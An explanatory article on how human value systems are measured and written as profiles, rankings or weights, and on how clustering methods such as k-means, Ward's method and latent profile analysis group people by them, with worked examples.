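# Representing and grouping human value systems computationally

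## What is a value system, and what does it mean to group people by it?

A value system is the relative importance a person gives to different values. A value, in this sense, is a broad goal, such as security, achievement or care for others, that a person uses to judge actions and outcomes. Almost everybody favours both security and freedom, but people differ in how much of one they would give up to get more of the other. Psychologists have tried to measure these priorities with questionnaires since the 1930s, and sociologists, market researchers and, more recently, computer scientists have adopted their methods.

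To compare people, a researcher writes each person's value system as a list of scores, one for each value, called a value profile. An algorithm can then compare the profiles and sort thousands of people into clusters, which are groups with similar profiles. Researchers have made many such groupings but disagree about whether the clusters are real kinds of people or convenient divisions of a population that has no natural boundaries.

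### Values, attitudes and preferences

In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), the psychologist Shalom Schwartz listed five features on which most definitions of a value agree. A value is a belief, concerns a desirable end or way of behaving, holds across situations, guides people when they choose or evaluate, and is ranked by importance among the person's other values. By this definition, security and independence are values, while thirst and a preference for blue ties are not. The preference applies only to ties, so it doesn't help predict which job the person would take or how they would vote.

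Attitudes are closer to values and easy to confuse with them. An attitude is a set of beliefs about one object or situation, as the encyclopedia article *Social Values and Norms* explains, whereas a value is a single, general belief about what is desirable, which can apply to many objects. People can like or dislike skiing, for example, without basing that attitude on a value. Attitudes also range from strongly against something to strongly for it, while values range from less to more important. *Balancing novelty and familiarity* (Blomstervik, Olsen and Tudoran, 2026) draws this contrast from the psychology of attitudes.

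Most surveys have measured values through sets of attitude questions on religion, morality, politics or work. According to the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), this has left a piecemeal picture. It proposes asking instead about a small set of basic values that should bear on attitudes in all of these domains.

A score on a single value is a weak predictor of what a person will do. Most actions serve some values at the expense of others, and Schwartz (2022) holds in *Understanding values* that the trade-off among competing values guides behaviour. Someone who cares a great deal about security may still leave a safe job if they care more about novelty. Researchers who group people by their values therefore usually work with each person's whole profile of values.

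### From Rokeach's ranking to Schwartz's ten values

The American psychologist Milton Rokeach gave the classic definition of a value system in 1973. He called it "an enduring organization of beliefs" that runs "along a continuum of relative importance" (quoted in *Values*, Encyclopedia of Religion and Society). Rokeach supposed that all people hold the same 36 values. Eighteen are terminal values, or desirable end states, such as self-respect and pleasure, and eighteen are instrumental values, or desirable ways of behaving, such as politeness and courage. In his view, people differ only in how they order these values, so two people can both believe in honesty but give it different weight in their decisions. According to Steinert's *Psychology and Value* (2023), Rokeach thought this order was a crucial part of a person's identity.

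Eighteen values can be ranked in 18! orders, about 6.4 quadrillion, so there are far more possible value systems than people. Anyone who wants to group people by their rankings therefore has to decide how much difference to overlook, and the rankings alone don't determine how much.

Rokeach built his list without a theory of which values there are. He collected candidates from the literature, from interviews in Michigan and from words for personality traits, then pruned them until the remaining values overlapped as little as possible. Schwartz wanted a principled list, so he reasoned from three requirements that every society has to meet: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Values are the conscious goals through which people talk about these requirements. Conformity, for example, reflects the fact that groups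 do not last if their members act on every impulse that might hurt somebody else. Schwartz derived ten values this way. His overview, *Basic Human Values*, describes them roughly as follows.

| Value | What a person who holds it is after | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting for oneself; choosing, creating, exploring | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
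| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success, shown through competence that society recognises | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, of relationships and of oneself | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social rules | Conservation |
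| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one deals with regularly | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and concern for all people, and for nature | Self-transcendence |

Some neighbouring values in this list are easy to confuse. Achievement means performing well in the eyes of others, while power means holding a dominant position, and a person can want either without much wanting the other. Benevolence is concern for people in one's own circle, and universalism extends that concern to strangers and the natural world. Conformity means deferring to people whose expectations may change, such as parents or a boss, while tradition means deferring to customs fixed long ago.

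Among the four higher-order groups in the last column, openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. Schwartz derives these oppositions from what happens when people act on their values. Pursuing one's own success often gets in the way of helping people in need, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Seeking novelty tends to erode old customs, so stimulation conflicts with tradition. These conflicts and affinities arrange the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. *Measuring the refined theory of individual values* (2022) tested a later version with 19 values and found the predicted order around the circle across 49 cultural groups.

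Schwartz concedes that no study can establish for certain whether the list of ten values is complete. He considered an eleventh, spirituality, but doubted that people in all cultures would recognise it. When researchers in 18 countries added values they thought the survey lacked, he found that the additions behaved like members of the existing ten. Other theories use different lists, such as a more recent one by Valdiney Gouveia with six basic values. The choice of list affects any grouping, because an algorithm can only sort people by what the questionnaire asked them. If two people differ mainly in how much a spiritual life means to them, and the questionnaire doesn't cover it, they may well be put in the same cluster.

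Schwartz also differs from Rokeach in allowing two or more values to matter equally to a person. In Rokeach's scheme, every value ranks above or below every other. Allowing ties seems more realistic, and it accommodates people with no marked priorities.

### Studying values and studying people

Value data usually come as a large table. *Latent Profile Analysis of Human Values* (Schmidt, Seddig and colleagues, 2021), for instance, uses a table with a row for each of 41,293 European Social Survey respondents and a column for each of the ten Schwartz values. Each row is a value profile. Researchers can compare columns to see how the values relate to each other, or compare rows to find people with similar profiles.

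The variable-centred approach compares columns to find how values relate to one another, or to something else, across the whole sample. In an example from Schwartz, more than 35,000 respondents to the same survey said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Those who agreed more tended to score higher on universalism and hedonism, and lower on conformity and tradition. This finding relates values to an attitude but does not sort people into groups.

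Comparing rows is the person-centred approach. The researcher first looks for groups of people with similar profiles, then examines how those groups differ in their attitudes or behaviour.

A correlation between two values does not show whether people fall into separate groups. Suppose four people rate security and stimulation from 1 to 6, and their pairs of scores are (6, 1), (5, 2), (2, 5) and (1, 6). The more a person cares about security, the less they care about stimulation, and the correlation is exactly −1. The four people also form two groups with a gap between them. If we add two more people, with scores of (4, 3) and (3, 4), the correlation is still exactly −1, but the gap disappears and the six people are evenly spaced along a line. A variable-centred study would report the same result both times, so it could not distinguish separate groups from a gradient.

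The person-centred approach can also reveal combinations that a correlation does not show. Blomstervik and colleagues surveyed 498 American tourists on the six values that belong to openness to change (in which they include hedonism) and conservation. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical model that treats each person's scores as drawn from one of several hidden groups. Two of the four profiles they found were expected from the circle: a tradition-focused profile, whose members preferred familiar holidays, and a stimulation-focused one, whose members preferred new experiences. The other two were a "strong" profile, with high scores on both sets of values, which the circle treats as opposites, and a "weak" profile, with low scores on all six values. Blomstervik and colleagues conclude that opposing values can both be important to the same person.

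That may be right, but the strong and weak profiles are more doubtful than the other pair. Some people answer high on every question and some answer low, a habit that survey researchers call response style. Also, if a value system is the *relative* importance of values, then a person who scores 6 on everything has the same value system as a person who scores 2 on everything. A grouping that puts them at opposite ends is measuring something else, perhaps how strongly they hold any values at all.

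### Why people make groupings

One reason to group people by their values is to describe a population. The table that Schmidt and colleagues used holds more than 400,000 scores, too many for anyone to take in. An average profile summarizes them but can hide disagreement. If half a country puts tradition first and the other half puts it last, the average shows a moderate regard for tradition that hardly anyone holds. A handful of typical profiles, with the share of people closest to each, shows such disagreement. Schmidt and colleagues settled on eight profiles for Europe, which summarize the table in eighty scores and eight percentages.

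The other reason to group people is to make decisions for them when they differ. A tour operator cannot design a separate holiday for each customer and should not design just one for the average customer, so it designs a few. In health research, *Exploring self-rated health, physical activity, and social anxiety*, a study of Chinese university students, similarly warns that analyses of the average can hide differences within a population and lead to badly targeted help.

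Grouping people is a compromise between making one decision for everybody and making one for each person, and it becomes less useful as individual decisions become easier to make. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) wanted software to recognise which values a social media post expresses, partly so that platforms could rank posts with values in mind. Their 1,079 raters often disagreed about what a given post expressed. The researchers used a small number of each rater's answers to adjust the software's predictions to that person, rather than sorting the raters into groups.

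### What a grouping claims

A claim such as "there are four value groups among these tourists" has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, the four groups are a useful summary. The people in each group are fairly similar, and the summary loses little that matters for its purpose, though someone with a different purpose might reasonably group the tourists differently. Pollsters use age brackets in this way. They learn something by dividing people at 35, even though people don't change suddenly at that age.

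On the strong reading, the groups are value types, meaning real kinds of people whose boundaries would appear in the data whichever algorithm was used. (Schwartz's 1994 paper uses "value types" for his ten kinds of value, not for kinds of people.) If the types are real and the questionnaire captures what sets them apart, few people should have profiles that fall between them, and different methods applied to fresh samples should recover much the same groups. A grouping that fails all these tests can still be a good summary.

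In *What are the true clusters?*, the statistician Christian Hennig (2015) makes much the same distinction for cluster analysis in general. He separates "realist" aims, where the researcher hopes to discover a structure that already exists, from "constructive" aims, where the researcher wants to split up the data for practical reasons, whether or not the groups differ in any essential way. Delimiting biological species is a realist aim, while market segmentation would ordinarily be a constructive one.

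Hennig adds that the line between the two is not sharp, since researchers cannot tell from data alone which structure is real and have to say what would count as real. In his example, male and female are meaningful categories, yet men's and women's answers to an attitude survey may not form separate clusters, or even differ. A society could therefore have real divisions even if its members' value scores form no clusters. The lack of clusters would show only that people's values, as the survey measured them, do not split along those divisions.

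Writers often slip between the two readings within a paragraph. *Emotional–Social Intelligence Profiles and Adaptive Professional Functioning Among Teachers* presents the person-centred approach as a way to learn "what types of people exist", and *Affective super-traits and/or individual patterns* says it tests statistically whether the subgroups exist. Both are examples of the strong reading. The German philosopher Eduard Spranger, who worked in an older tradition, was more careful. He described six personality types, each with its own leading value. The theoretical person seeks truth, for example, and the political person seeks power. But as Steinert stresses, these were ideal types, and actual people are often mixtures. They are reference points for locating a person and don't imply that people cluster around them.

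The choice of reading matters more for some uses of the groups than for others. The tour operator needs only the weak reading. If its customers lie along a gradient, two people with nearly identical values will sometimes receive different brochures because they fall on either side of an arbitrary line, but this hardly matters for holidays. It would matter much more if the groups determined who received which medical advice, or whose priorities a public policy took into account.

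## How is a value system written down so that two can be compared?

To group people by their values, a researcher has to measure how far apart any two of them are. That distance depends on how the researcher records their value systems. Two people can be close in one kind of record and opposites in another, and no grouping algorithm can recover a difference that the record leaves out.

### Ratings

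Most studies begin with ratings. Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people in a sentence or two each, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich. Respondents rate how similar each person is to themselves, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 portraits, two or three for each of Schwartz's ten values. Averaging a respondent's answers for each value gives a profile of ten scores. In the older Schwartz Value Survey, respondents directly rate how important each value is as a guiding principle, from 0 to 7, or −1 if it is "opposed to my values".

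Euclidean distance is a simple measure of how far apart two profiles are. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two people's scores on each value. Suppose three people rate security, freedom, care and success, in that order. A answers 6, 5, 6, 5; B answers 4, 3, 4, 3; and C answers 5, 6, 5, 6. A and B both rate security and care above freedom and success, while C does the opposite.

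| Pair | Distance, raw scores | Distance, after subtracting each person's mean | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| B and C | 4.5 | 2 | −1 |

On the raw scores, A is closer to C, who has the opposite priorities, than to B, who has the same ones, because B gives lower answers throughout. The usual remedy is centring, which subtracts each person's average score from all of their scores. A's average is 5.5 and B's is 3.5, so both profiles become 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5. C is then at a distance of 2 from both.

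The last column gives the correlation between the two people's scores, which measures whether the scores rise and fall together. Like centring, correlation ignores level, but it also ignores how much each person's scores vary. Suppose a fourth person, D, answers 6, 1, 6, 1. D's correlation with A is 1, but the distance between their centred profiles is 4, because D distinguishes sharply between the values and A hardly does. A researcher who uses correlation therefore treats A and D as having the same value system.

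### What centring removes

Schwartz recommends centring because people use rating scales differently and because he thinks the trade-offs among values guide behaviour. If B rates everything low out of habit, centring removes that response style without losing anything of interest.

*Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) argues that centring, which subtracts a person's average rating from each of their ratings, may lose a good deal of information. People who rate every value low may not care much about values as guides to living, and people who rate many of them high may be more "value-guided" in general. In each of five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran, Borg and Bardi compared people's average rating with the first principal component of the ten values, the single dimension along which people's scores vary most. The two correlated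 at between 0.978 and 0.995, and the component accounted for between 27% and 46% of the variance. Centring therefore removes almost all of the variation along the dimension on which people differ most.

The ratings alone don't show whether that difference is habit or conviction, and other evidence is mixed. Borg and Bardi cite a study of personality questionnaires in which the expected five traits appeared clearly among people with little schooling only after the researchers subtracted each person's mean. That suggests the mean was mostly a habit of agreeing. They also cite a longitudinal study that advised against such corrections because response styles overlap with people's actual personality and values. *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values* (ipsatization is the general term for adjustments like centring) reviews the proposed explanations, including response style, a wish to look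 good and an overall level of motivation, and finds that none has been shown to be the sole cause. In its simulation, centring tended to make bias worse when the values were positively correlated, though leaving scores uncentred can also cause bias.

Centring also creates some of the opposition between values, because the ten centred scores always add up to zero. If one goes up, others must go down. If all ten vary equally, the average correlation between two of them has to be −1/9, whatever people believe. (The variance of their sum is zero, so the ten variances and the ninety covariances have to cancel.) Borg and Bardi point to a meta-analysis in which agreeableness, a personality trait, correlated at −0.57 with centred scores for power but only −0.25 with raw ones. The two figures come from different studies, so centring may not explain the whole gap.

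An alternative is to estimate how high or low each person tends to answer overall as part of the statistical model. Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2014), in *Schwartz values in Europe*, did not want to subtract means because they regarded the answers as only ordered categories. Instead, they added a "method factor" to their latent class analysis and estimated it together with the groups. This factor can shift all 21 of a person's answers up or down together.

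If a value system is defined as the *relative* importance of values, centring each person's scores fits that definition, and a researcher can still keep each person's mean as a separate variable. Researchers should state whether they centred the scores, because this can change how many clusters an analysis finds.

### Rankings and forced choices

Another way to deal with response style is to ask questions that prevent it. Somebody who has to rank ten values can't put them all at the top. Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues point out in *On the relative importance of personal values* that relative importance is central to Schwartz's theory, yet the instruments used to validate it had people rate each value separately and then compared the ratings statistically. Their respondents instead compared values two at a time on a computer. Comparing every pair of ten values takes 45 questions. Best-worst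 questions, in which the respondent picks the most and least important values from a small set, are quicker. With four values in the set, the two picks settle five of the six pairs.

*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) defines a value system as a set of values and a ranking of them. The ranking can include ties, but every value has to be comparable with every other. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues concede that this requirement may be too strict, since a person might find two values impossible to compare.

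Kendall's tau measures how similar two people's rankings of values are. It is the number of pairs of values they order the same way minus the number they order differently, all divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose one person ranks security, freedom, care, success, and another ranks freedom, security, care, success. They agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The share of pairs ordered differently, here one in six, is called the discordance. Without ties, tau equals 1 minus twice the discordance.

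A ranking doesn't record how much more a person values one thing than another. A person who puts security barely ahead of freedom has the same ranking as one who would give up nearly all their freedom to be safe. Kendall's tau also counts every reversed pair equally, wherever it falls in the ranking and whichever values it involves. Someone who swaps benevolence with universalism, its neighbour on Schwartz's circle, can be as far from the original ranking as someone who swaps benevolence with power. Euclidean distance and Spearman's rank correlation, which is an ordinary correlation computed on ranks, also don't account for how closely related the values are.

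*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compares people using optimal transport, a measure that takes account of which values are alike. It finds the least total movement needed to turn one person's distribution of importance into another's, counting a shift between dissimilar values as a longer move than a shift between similar ones. The result depends on how the researcher decides which values are similar. The paper compares numerical representations of the phrases that describe the values, so its distances reflect similarity of wording as well as of motive.

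### Weights and audiences

Weights that sum to one are a common format in computer science. The simplest way to get them is to divide each of a person's ratings by their total. This looks like centring but behaves differently, because it preserves ratios between scores rather than differences. A's weights come to 0.27, 0.23, 0.27, 0.23, and B's to 0.29, 0.21, 0.29, 0.21. They are now close, but they no longer coincide. The weights also depend on where the scale starts. Yao and colleagues code the six answers of the Portrait Values Questionnaire from 0 to 5 where others use 1 to 6, and dividing by the total would give different weights under the two codings. Centred scores would be the same under both. (For the questionnaire they do centre; they divide by the total only for values that people list in answer to open questions.)

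Weights allow for trade-offs of different sizes, which an ordering does not. The value-based argumentation frameworks that computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon published in 2003 use orderings. A framework contains arguments, which ones attack which, and the value each promotes. An "audience" is an ordering of the values. An attack succeeds for an audience unless that audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Suppose one villager argues for wind turbines to protect the climate, and another objects that they would ruin the view. The objection fails for an audience that ranks climate above scenery, but defeats the argument for turbines if the ranking is reversed.

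This is a natural way to model a debate, since people often defend a position by naming the value they put first. But the ranking ignores amounts, so for an audience that ranks climate above scenery, a trivial cut in emissions would justify spoiling an entire coastline. Two people can also be compared by the arguments each accepts under the framework. Two audiences with different orderings can accept exactly the same arguments if no attack involves a pair of values that they rank differently.

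### From values to options

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, build the options into the definition. They start with a grounding, a rule saying which of two options serves a given value better in a particular setting. Each value thus has its own ordering of the options, and an alignment score expresses that ordering as a number for each option. A person's value system is then their overall ordering of the options, derived from the grounding. A value system function represents it by multiplying each alignment score by the person's weight for that value and adding up the results:

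score(option) = w₁ × A₁(option) + w₂ × A₂(option) + … + wₘ × Aₘ(option)

Here A₁ is the option's alignment with the first value and w₁ is the person's weight for that value. The weights are positive and sum to one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose a weighted sum because it is simple and easy to interpret. A weighted sum poorly represents a person who insists on a minimum of safety before considering anything else, because enough comfort can always make up for danger.

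Suppose a traveller cares about thrift and comfort. A slow, cheap train scores 2 for thrift and 0 for comfort, and an express scores 0 for thrift and 3 for comfort. If the traveller gives thrift a weight of 0.7 and comfort a weight of 0.3, the slow train's weighted total is 1.4 and the express's is 0.9, so the traveller prefers the slow train.

Real travellers are not perfectly consistent. The Bradley-Terry model turns the scores S of two options, a and b, into the probability of choosing one over the other:

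P(a over b) = exp S(a) / (exp S(a) + exp S(b))

For the two trains this gives exp 1.4 / (exp 1.4 + exp 0.9), or about 0.62. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the difference grows. If a person picks one option nearly every time, the difference is probably large, so the model can recover some of the strength of preference that a single ranking loses.

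Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compare two value systems by their discordance over options rather than over values. This is the share of the option pairs compared by people in the data on which the two systems favour different options. In the train example, the traveller prefers the slow train if their weight on thrift is above 0.6, so travellers with weights of 0.59 and 0.61 disagree about this pair, while travellers with 0.61 and 0.99 agree. Averaging over many pairs makes such jumps smaller, but the result still depends on which options people compared. This dependence is appropriate for decisions about those options but less helpful for describing people in general.

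Two people's weights are comparable only if they share a grounding. Suppose we measured comfort in units half the size, so that the express scored 6 instead of 3. The traveller's weight on thrift would have to rise from 0.7 to about 0.82 to keep the same balance between the trains, although nothing about the traveller had changed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore assume that a society largely agrees on what serves each value. To check this, they define coherence as the share of people's judgements about what serves each value that a common grounding reproduces. An algorithm can learn such a grounding from data, but the assumption that people largely agree needs separate testing.

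### Reading values from choices and reasons

Inferring values from choices is harder because different values can lead to the same choice. Someone who installs solar panels may care about the environment, their electricity bill, or both.

Liscio and colleagues studied this problem with data from a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policy options, and 876 also wrote at least one reason. Annotators had labelled the reasons with values, and Liscio and colleagues kept the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

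The simplest method uses only the points that participants gave to the options. It starts with a table of which values are relevant to which options, then scores each value by adding up the points a participant gave to the options it is relevant to. If someone splits their points across the six options as 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20, cost-effectiveness gets 100, cooperation 80, nature 70, leadership 60 and self-determination 30. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six options, so it got 100 points from every participant and ranked first or joint first however they voted.

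The best method also used the written reasons. For example, if a participant supported an option and mentioned self-determination but not cost-effectiveness, the method deleted the link between cost-effectiveness and that option for that participant, then recalculated the ranking. Two evaluators saw the participants' points and reasons, but not the computed rankings, and judged which of two values mattered more to a participant. Where the evaluators agreed, the best method matched them 2.64 times as often as the points alone did. A method that only counted the values mentioned in the reasons did almost as well.

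The improvement over points alone is believable, but the test favoured methods that rely on reasons, since the evaluators read the same reasons. Nobody asked the participants themselves, and the evaluators agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons they both made, although these were hard cases, chosen because the methods disagreed. The average Kemeny distance between rankings from points alone and rankings from reasons alone was 8, out of a maximum of 20 for five values. This distance counts 2 for every reversed pair and 1 for every pair tied in only one of the rankings.

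Yao and colleagues also found that people can hold the same position because of different values. One participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for misinformation, but the first mainly valued accuracy and the second public order. Choices can also reflect things other than values. Yao and colleagues examined people's explanations of why they preferred one chatbot answer to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Agreement with the answer's values appeared in only 11.4% of the explanations, while helpfulness appeared in 55.7%.

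### Do people mean the same thing by a value?

Two people who both rate humility at 5 may have different things in mind, but every measure above treats them as agreeing. Epstein and colleagues' study of posts on X (formerly Twitter) gives an idea of how much people differ. Its raters, all American, each judged how strongly 30 posts expressed each of 19 Schwartz values, on a scale from 0 to 6. The study collected 32,370 sets of ratings on 5,211 posts. The raters first had to complete a training exercise and pass a short test on what the values meant.

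Agreement between raters was still low. Across the 19 values, the average rank correlation was 0.201 between two raters of the same post and 0.260 between one rater and the consensus of the others. For example, raters of a post stating that not all disabilities are visible agreed that it expressed concern for all people and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Overall, raters disagreed most about humility and caring, where individual ratings differed from the consensus by about 1.6 points on average. They disagreed least about personal security, where the difference was 0.4 points, though this may only be because few posts had anything to do with it.

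Epstein and colleagues warn that the correlation makes agreement look worse than it was. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are zero, and a small change in one rating can reorder many values. If two raters each see one value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is about −0.05. If both see no values, the correlation is undefined and the pair drops out, although the raters agree perfectly. The entry test was also lenient, requiring only two correct answers out of four.

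Carelessness could also explain low agreement between raters, but probably not all of it. Epstein and colleagues trained a model to predict the consensus, and its predictions correlated with individual raters' answers at 0.294. When the model also used 25 other answers from the same rater, the correlation rose to 0.334. Individual raters therefore have consistent ways of reading values into posts, although the gain is modest and most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

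The study also found that, for eight of the 19 values, including achievement and stimulation, how much a rater held the value predicted how readily they saw it in a post. This is a more serious problem for the weights-and-grounding model, which assumes that people share a grounding and differ only in their weights. If caring about achievement also makes a person see it in more places, differences in weights are confounded with differences in grounding. The study covered what posts express, not which policies or train journeys serve a value, and people may agree more about train journeys. But it is doubtful that people share a meaning for broad words such as humility and caring.

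### Does a general profile hold in particular situations?

A questionnaire measures values in the abstract, on the assumption that the answers reflect how people judge concrete cases. Yao and colleagues tested this assumption with Re³Culture, a dataset covering 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. All 924 filled in the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. About 500 also worked through about a dozen concrete questions each, on subjects such as family, work and law. For each question, they chose the values that mattered to their judgement, usually about three, ranked them, and wrote an answer.

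A language model then translated the chosen values into Schwartz's ten values, and the researchers checked whether each person's questionnaire scores put pairs of values in the same order as that person's ranking for the question. The scores predicted the order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A person's own scores did better than those of people with dissimilar values, so they contained some information, but very little about any single case.

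The order of the values also changed with the subject. On questions about law, rights and social justice, the average share of importance was 0.201 for conformity and 0.153 for self-direction. On questions about personal life choices, it was 0.115 for conformity and 0.361 for self-direction. Yao and colleagues conclude that abstract profiles can help characterise people and groups, but that researchers who want to guide decisions in concrete situations should observe values in those situations.

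The result is discouraging for predicting a single decision from a questionnaire. Measurement error accounts for part of it, because two or three portraits per value give only a rough score, and any random mistakes by the language model would pull the figure towards 50%.

It is less clear that people's value systems changed from one subject to the next. In the weighted sum, a value's effect on a decision depends on both its weight and how much the options differ on it. A person with fixed weights would still name self-direction more often when choosing a career than when judging a law, because the career options differ more in how much freedom they offer. Asking people which values mattered to a judgement captures both factors together. To separate them, a study would also have to measure how well each person thinks each option serves each value.

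## How do the grouping algorithms work, and what does each assume?

Most grouping algorithms that researchers apply to values assume that members of a group have profiles close to a common average. A few assume instead that members connect their values in the same way, and these can put two people with opposite priorities into one group.

### k-means

k-means sorts people into k clusters, where the researcher chooses k. It starts from k provisional centres, often the profiles of k people picked at random, and then repeats two steps. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, and then it moves each centre to the average profile of the people assigned to it. It stops when nobody changes cluster.

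Suppose six people rate security and stimulation from 1 to 6. We ask for two clusters and happen to start from Ada's and Cal's profiles.

| Person | Security, stimulation | Distance to Ada's profile | Distance to Cal's profile | Nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 6, 2 | 0 | 1.4 | Ada's |
| Ben | 6, 1 | 1 | 2.2 | Ada's |
| Cal | 5, 3 | 1.4 | 0 | Cal's |
| Dee | 1, 5 | 5.8 | 4.5 | Cal's |
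| Eve | 2, 6 | 5.7 | 4.2 | Cal's |
| Fay | 3, 4 | 3.6 | 2.2 | Cal's |

Ada and Ben form one cluster, with an average of (6, 1.5). The other four form the second, with an average of (2.75, 4.5). These averages become the new centres, which completes one round. Cal is now 1.8 from Ada and Ben's centre and 2.7 from his own, so he joins them in the next round. The centres move to (5.67, 2) and (2, 5). Nobody else changes cluster, so the algorithm stops. The final clusters are Ada, Ben and Cal, who all put security first, and Dee, Eve and Fay, who all put stimulation first.

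The algorithm is designed to minimise W, the sum of each person's squared distance from the centre of their cluster. In the example, W falls from 14.25 after the first round to 6.67 at the end. Neither step can increase W, so the algorithm must eventually stop, but another division may have a lower W. Researchers therefore run it from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest W.

K-means measures distance the same way in every direction, so it works best when the groups are round and about equally wide. The boundary between two clusters always lies halfway between their centres, so if a large, spread-out group is next to a small, tight one, k-means assigns some of the large group's members to the small one. It may also split a long, thin group in two.

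Values with more widely spread ratings also have more influence on the distances between people. If people's ratings of tradition have twice the standard deviation of their ratings of benevolence, tradition contributes four times as much to the squared distances. A researcher can prevent this by rescaling the ratings of every value to the same spread, but then a value on which people hardly differ counts as much as one on which they differ sharply.

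### Ward's method

Ward's method builds clusters from the bottom up. Every person starts as a cluster of one. At each step the algorithm joins the two clusters whose merger increases W the least, and it continues until everybody is in a single cluster. The increase depends on the sizes of the two clusters, m₁ and m₂, and on how far apart their averages are:

increase in W = m₁ × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × (distance between the averages)²

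For the same six people, the mergers go as follows.

| Step | Clusters joined | Increase in W | Clusters left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada with Ben | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | Dee with Eve | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Cal with Ada and Ben | 2.17 | 3 |
| 4 | Fay with Dee and Eve | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | Ada, Ben and Cal with Dee, Eve and Fay | 33.67 | 1 |

The program doesn't have to go back to the raw scores after each merger. The Lance–Williams formula gives the cost of joining a new cluster, made from clusters 1 and 2, to any cluster 3:

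cost(12, 3) = [(m₁ + m₃) × cost(1, 3) + (m₂ + m₃) × cost(2, 3) − m₃ × cost(1, 2)] / (m₁ + m₂ + m₃)

Joining Cal to Ada alone would have a merge score of 1, and joining him to Ben alone would have a score of 2.5. Joining Ada to Ben had a score of 0.5. The formula gives (2 × 1 + 2 × 2.5 − 0.5)/3, or 2.17, for joining Cal to the pair, as in the table.

The mergers form a tree. Each person is a leaf, and each merger is a fork whose height shows how dissimilar the two merged groups are. Cutting the tree at some height leaves separate branches, which are the clusters. To get k clusters, the researcher undoes the last k − 1 mergers, so the number of clusters doesn't have to be fixed in advance, as *Classification of realisations of random sets* (2025) notes. In the example, the last merger is much higher than the others, which would tempt most people to cut just below it. Whether such a jump is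 good evidence for two groups is part of the problem of choosing k.

Because it uses W, Ward's method favours the same compact, round clusters as k-means. But it never undoes a merger, so a pair joined early stays together even if later mergers make that look like a mistake. Its clusters are therefore nested, and going from three clusters to two means merging two of them whole. With k-means, a cluster at k = 3 can contain people from both clusters at k = 2. Researchers often run Ward's method first and use the averages of its clusters as starting centres for k-means, which can then move people who ended up in the wrong cluster.

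Two programs that offer Ward's method may produce different trees from the same data. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, found that widely used software packages express the merging criterion differently. A study should therefore name the software as well as the method.

Both methods put every person in exactly one cluster, however poorly that person fits. *A New Method to Interpret Cluster Analysis Results* gives an example from outside value research, in which hierarchical and k-means clustering sorted 918 young adults into six types of attachment to their parents. In three of the six clusters, more than 5% of the members were atypical. The paper proposes computing each cluster's average from the typical members only, and then comparing the atypical members with the typical ones.

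### Latent profile analysis

Latent profile analysis begins with a model of how the scores arose. Schmidt and colleagues describe it as a process with two stages. The process first places each respondent in one of K hidden groups, with a probability equal to that group's share of the population. It then draws the respondent's score on each value from a normal distribution (a bell curve), whose mean and variance depend on the group and the value. If πₖ is the share of group k, the probability density of a profile x with M scores is

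p(x) = Σₖ πₖ × N(x₁; μₖ₁, σ²ₖ₁) × … × N(x_M; μₖ_M, σ²ₖ_M)

where N(x; μ, σ²) is the height at x of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Fitting the model means finding the shares, means and variances that make the observed profiles most probable.

The multiplication assumes local independence, which is the model's strongest assumption. Once we know which group a person belongs to, their score on one value doesn't help us predict their score on another. Tradition and conformity may be strongly correlated in the whole population, but the model can account for this only by having some groups score high on both values and others low on both. Accordingly, Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt point out in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* that the values have virtually no covariance within each of their classes.

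Latent profile analysis makes a strong assumption when it treats values as uncorrelated within each group. Schwartz's theory says that neighbouring values on the circle share a motive, which gives no reason to expect their correlation to vanish inside a group. If it doesn't vanish, the model can still approximate it by adding groups. Suppose people vary smoothly from low tradition and low conformity to high tradition and high conformity. A model with four groups would place the groups spaced along this range, and the resulting profiles would look like four kinds of people.

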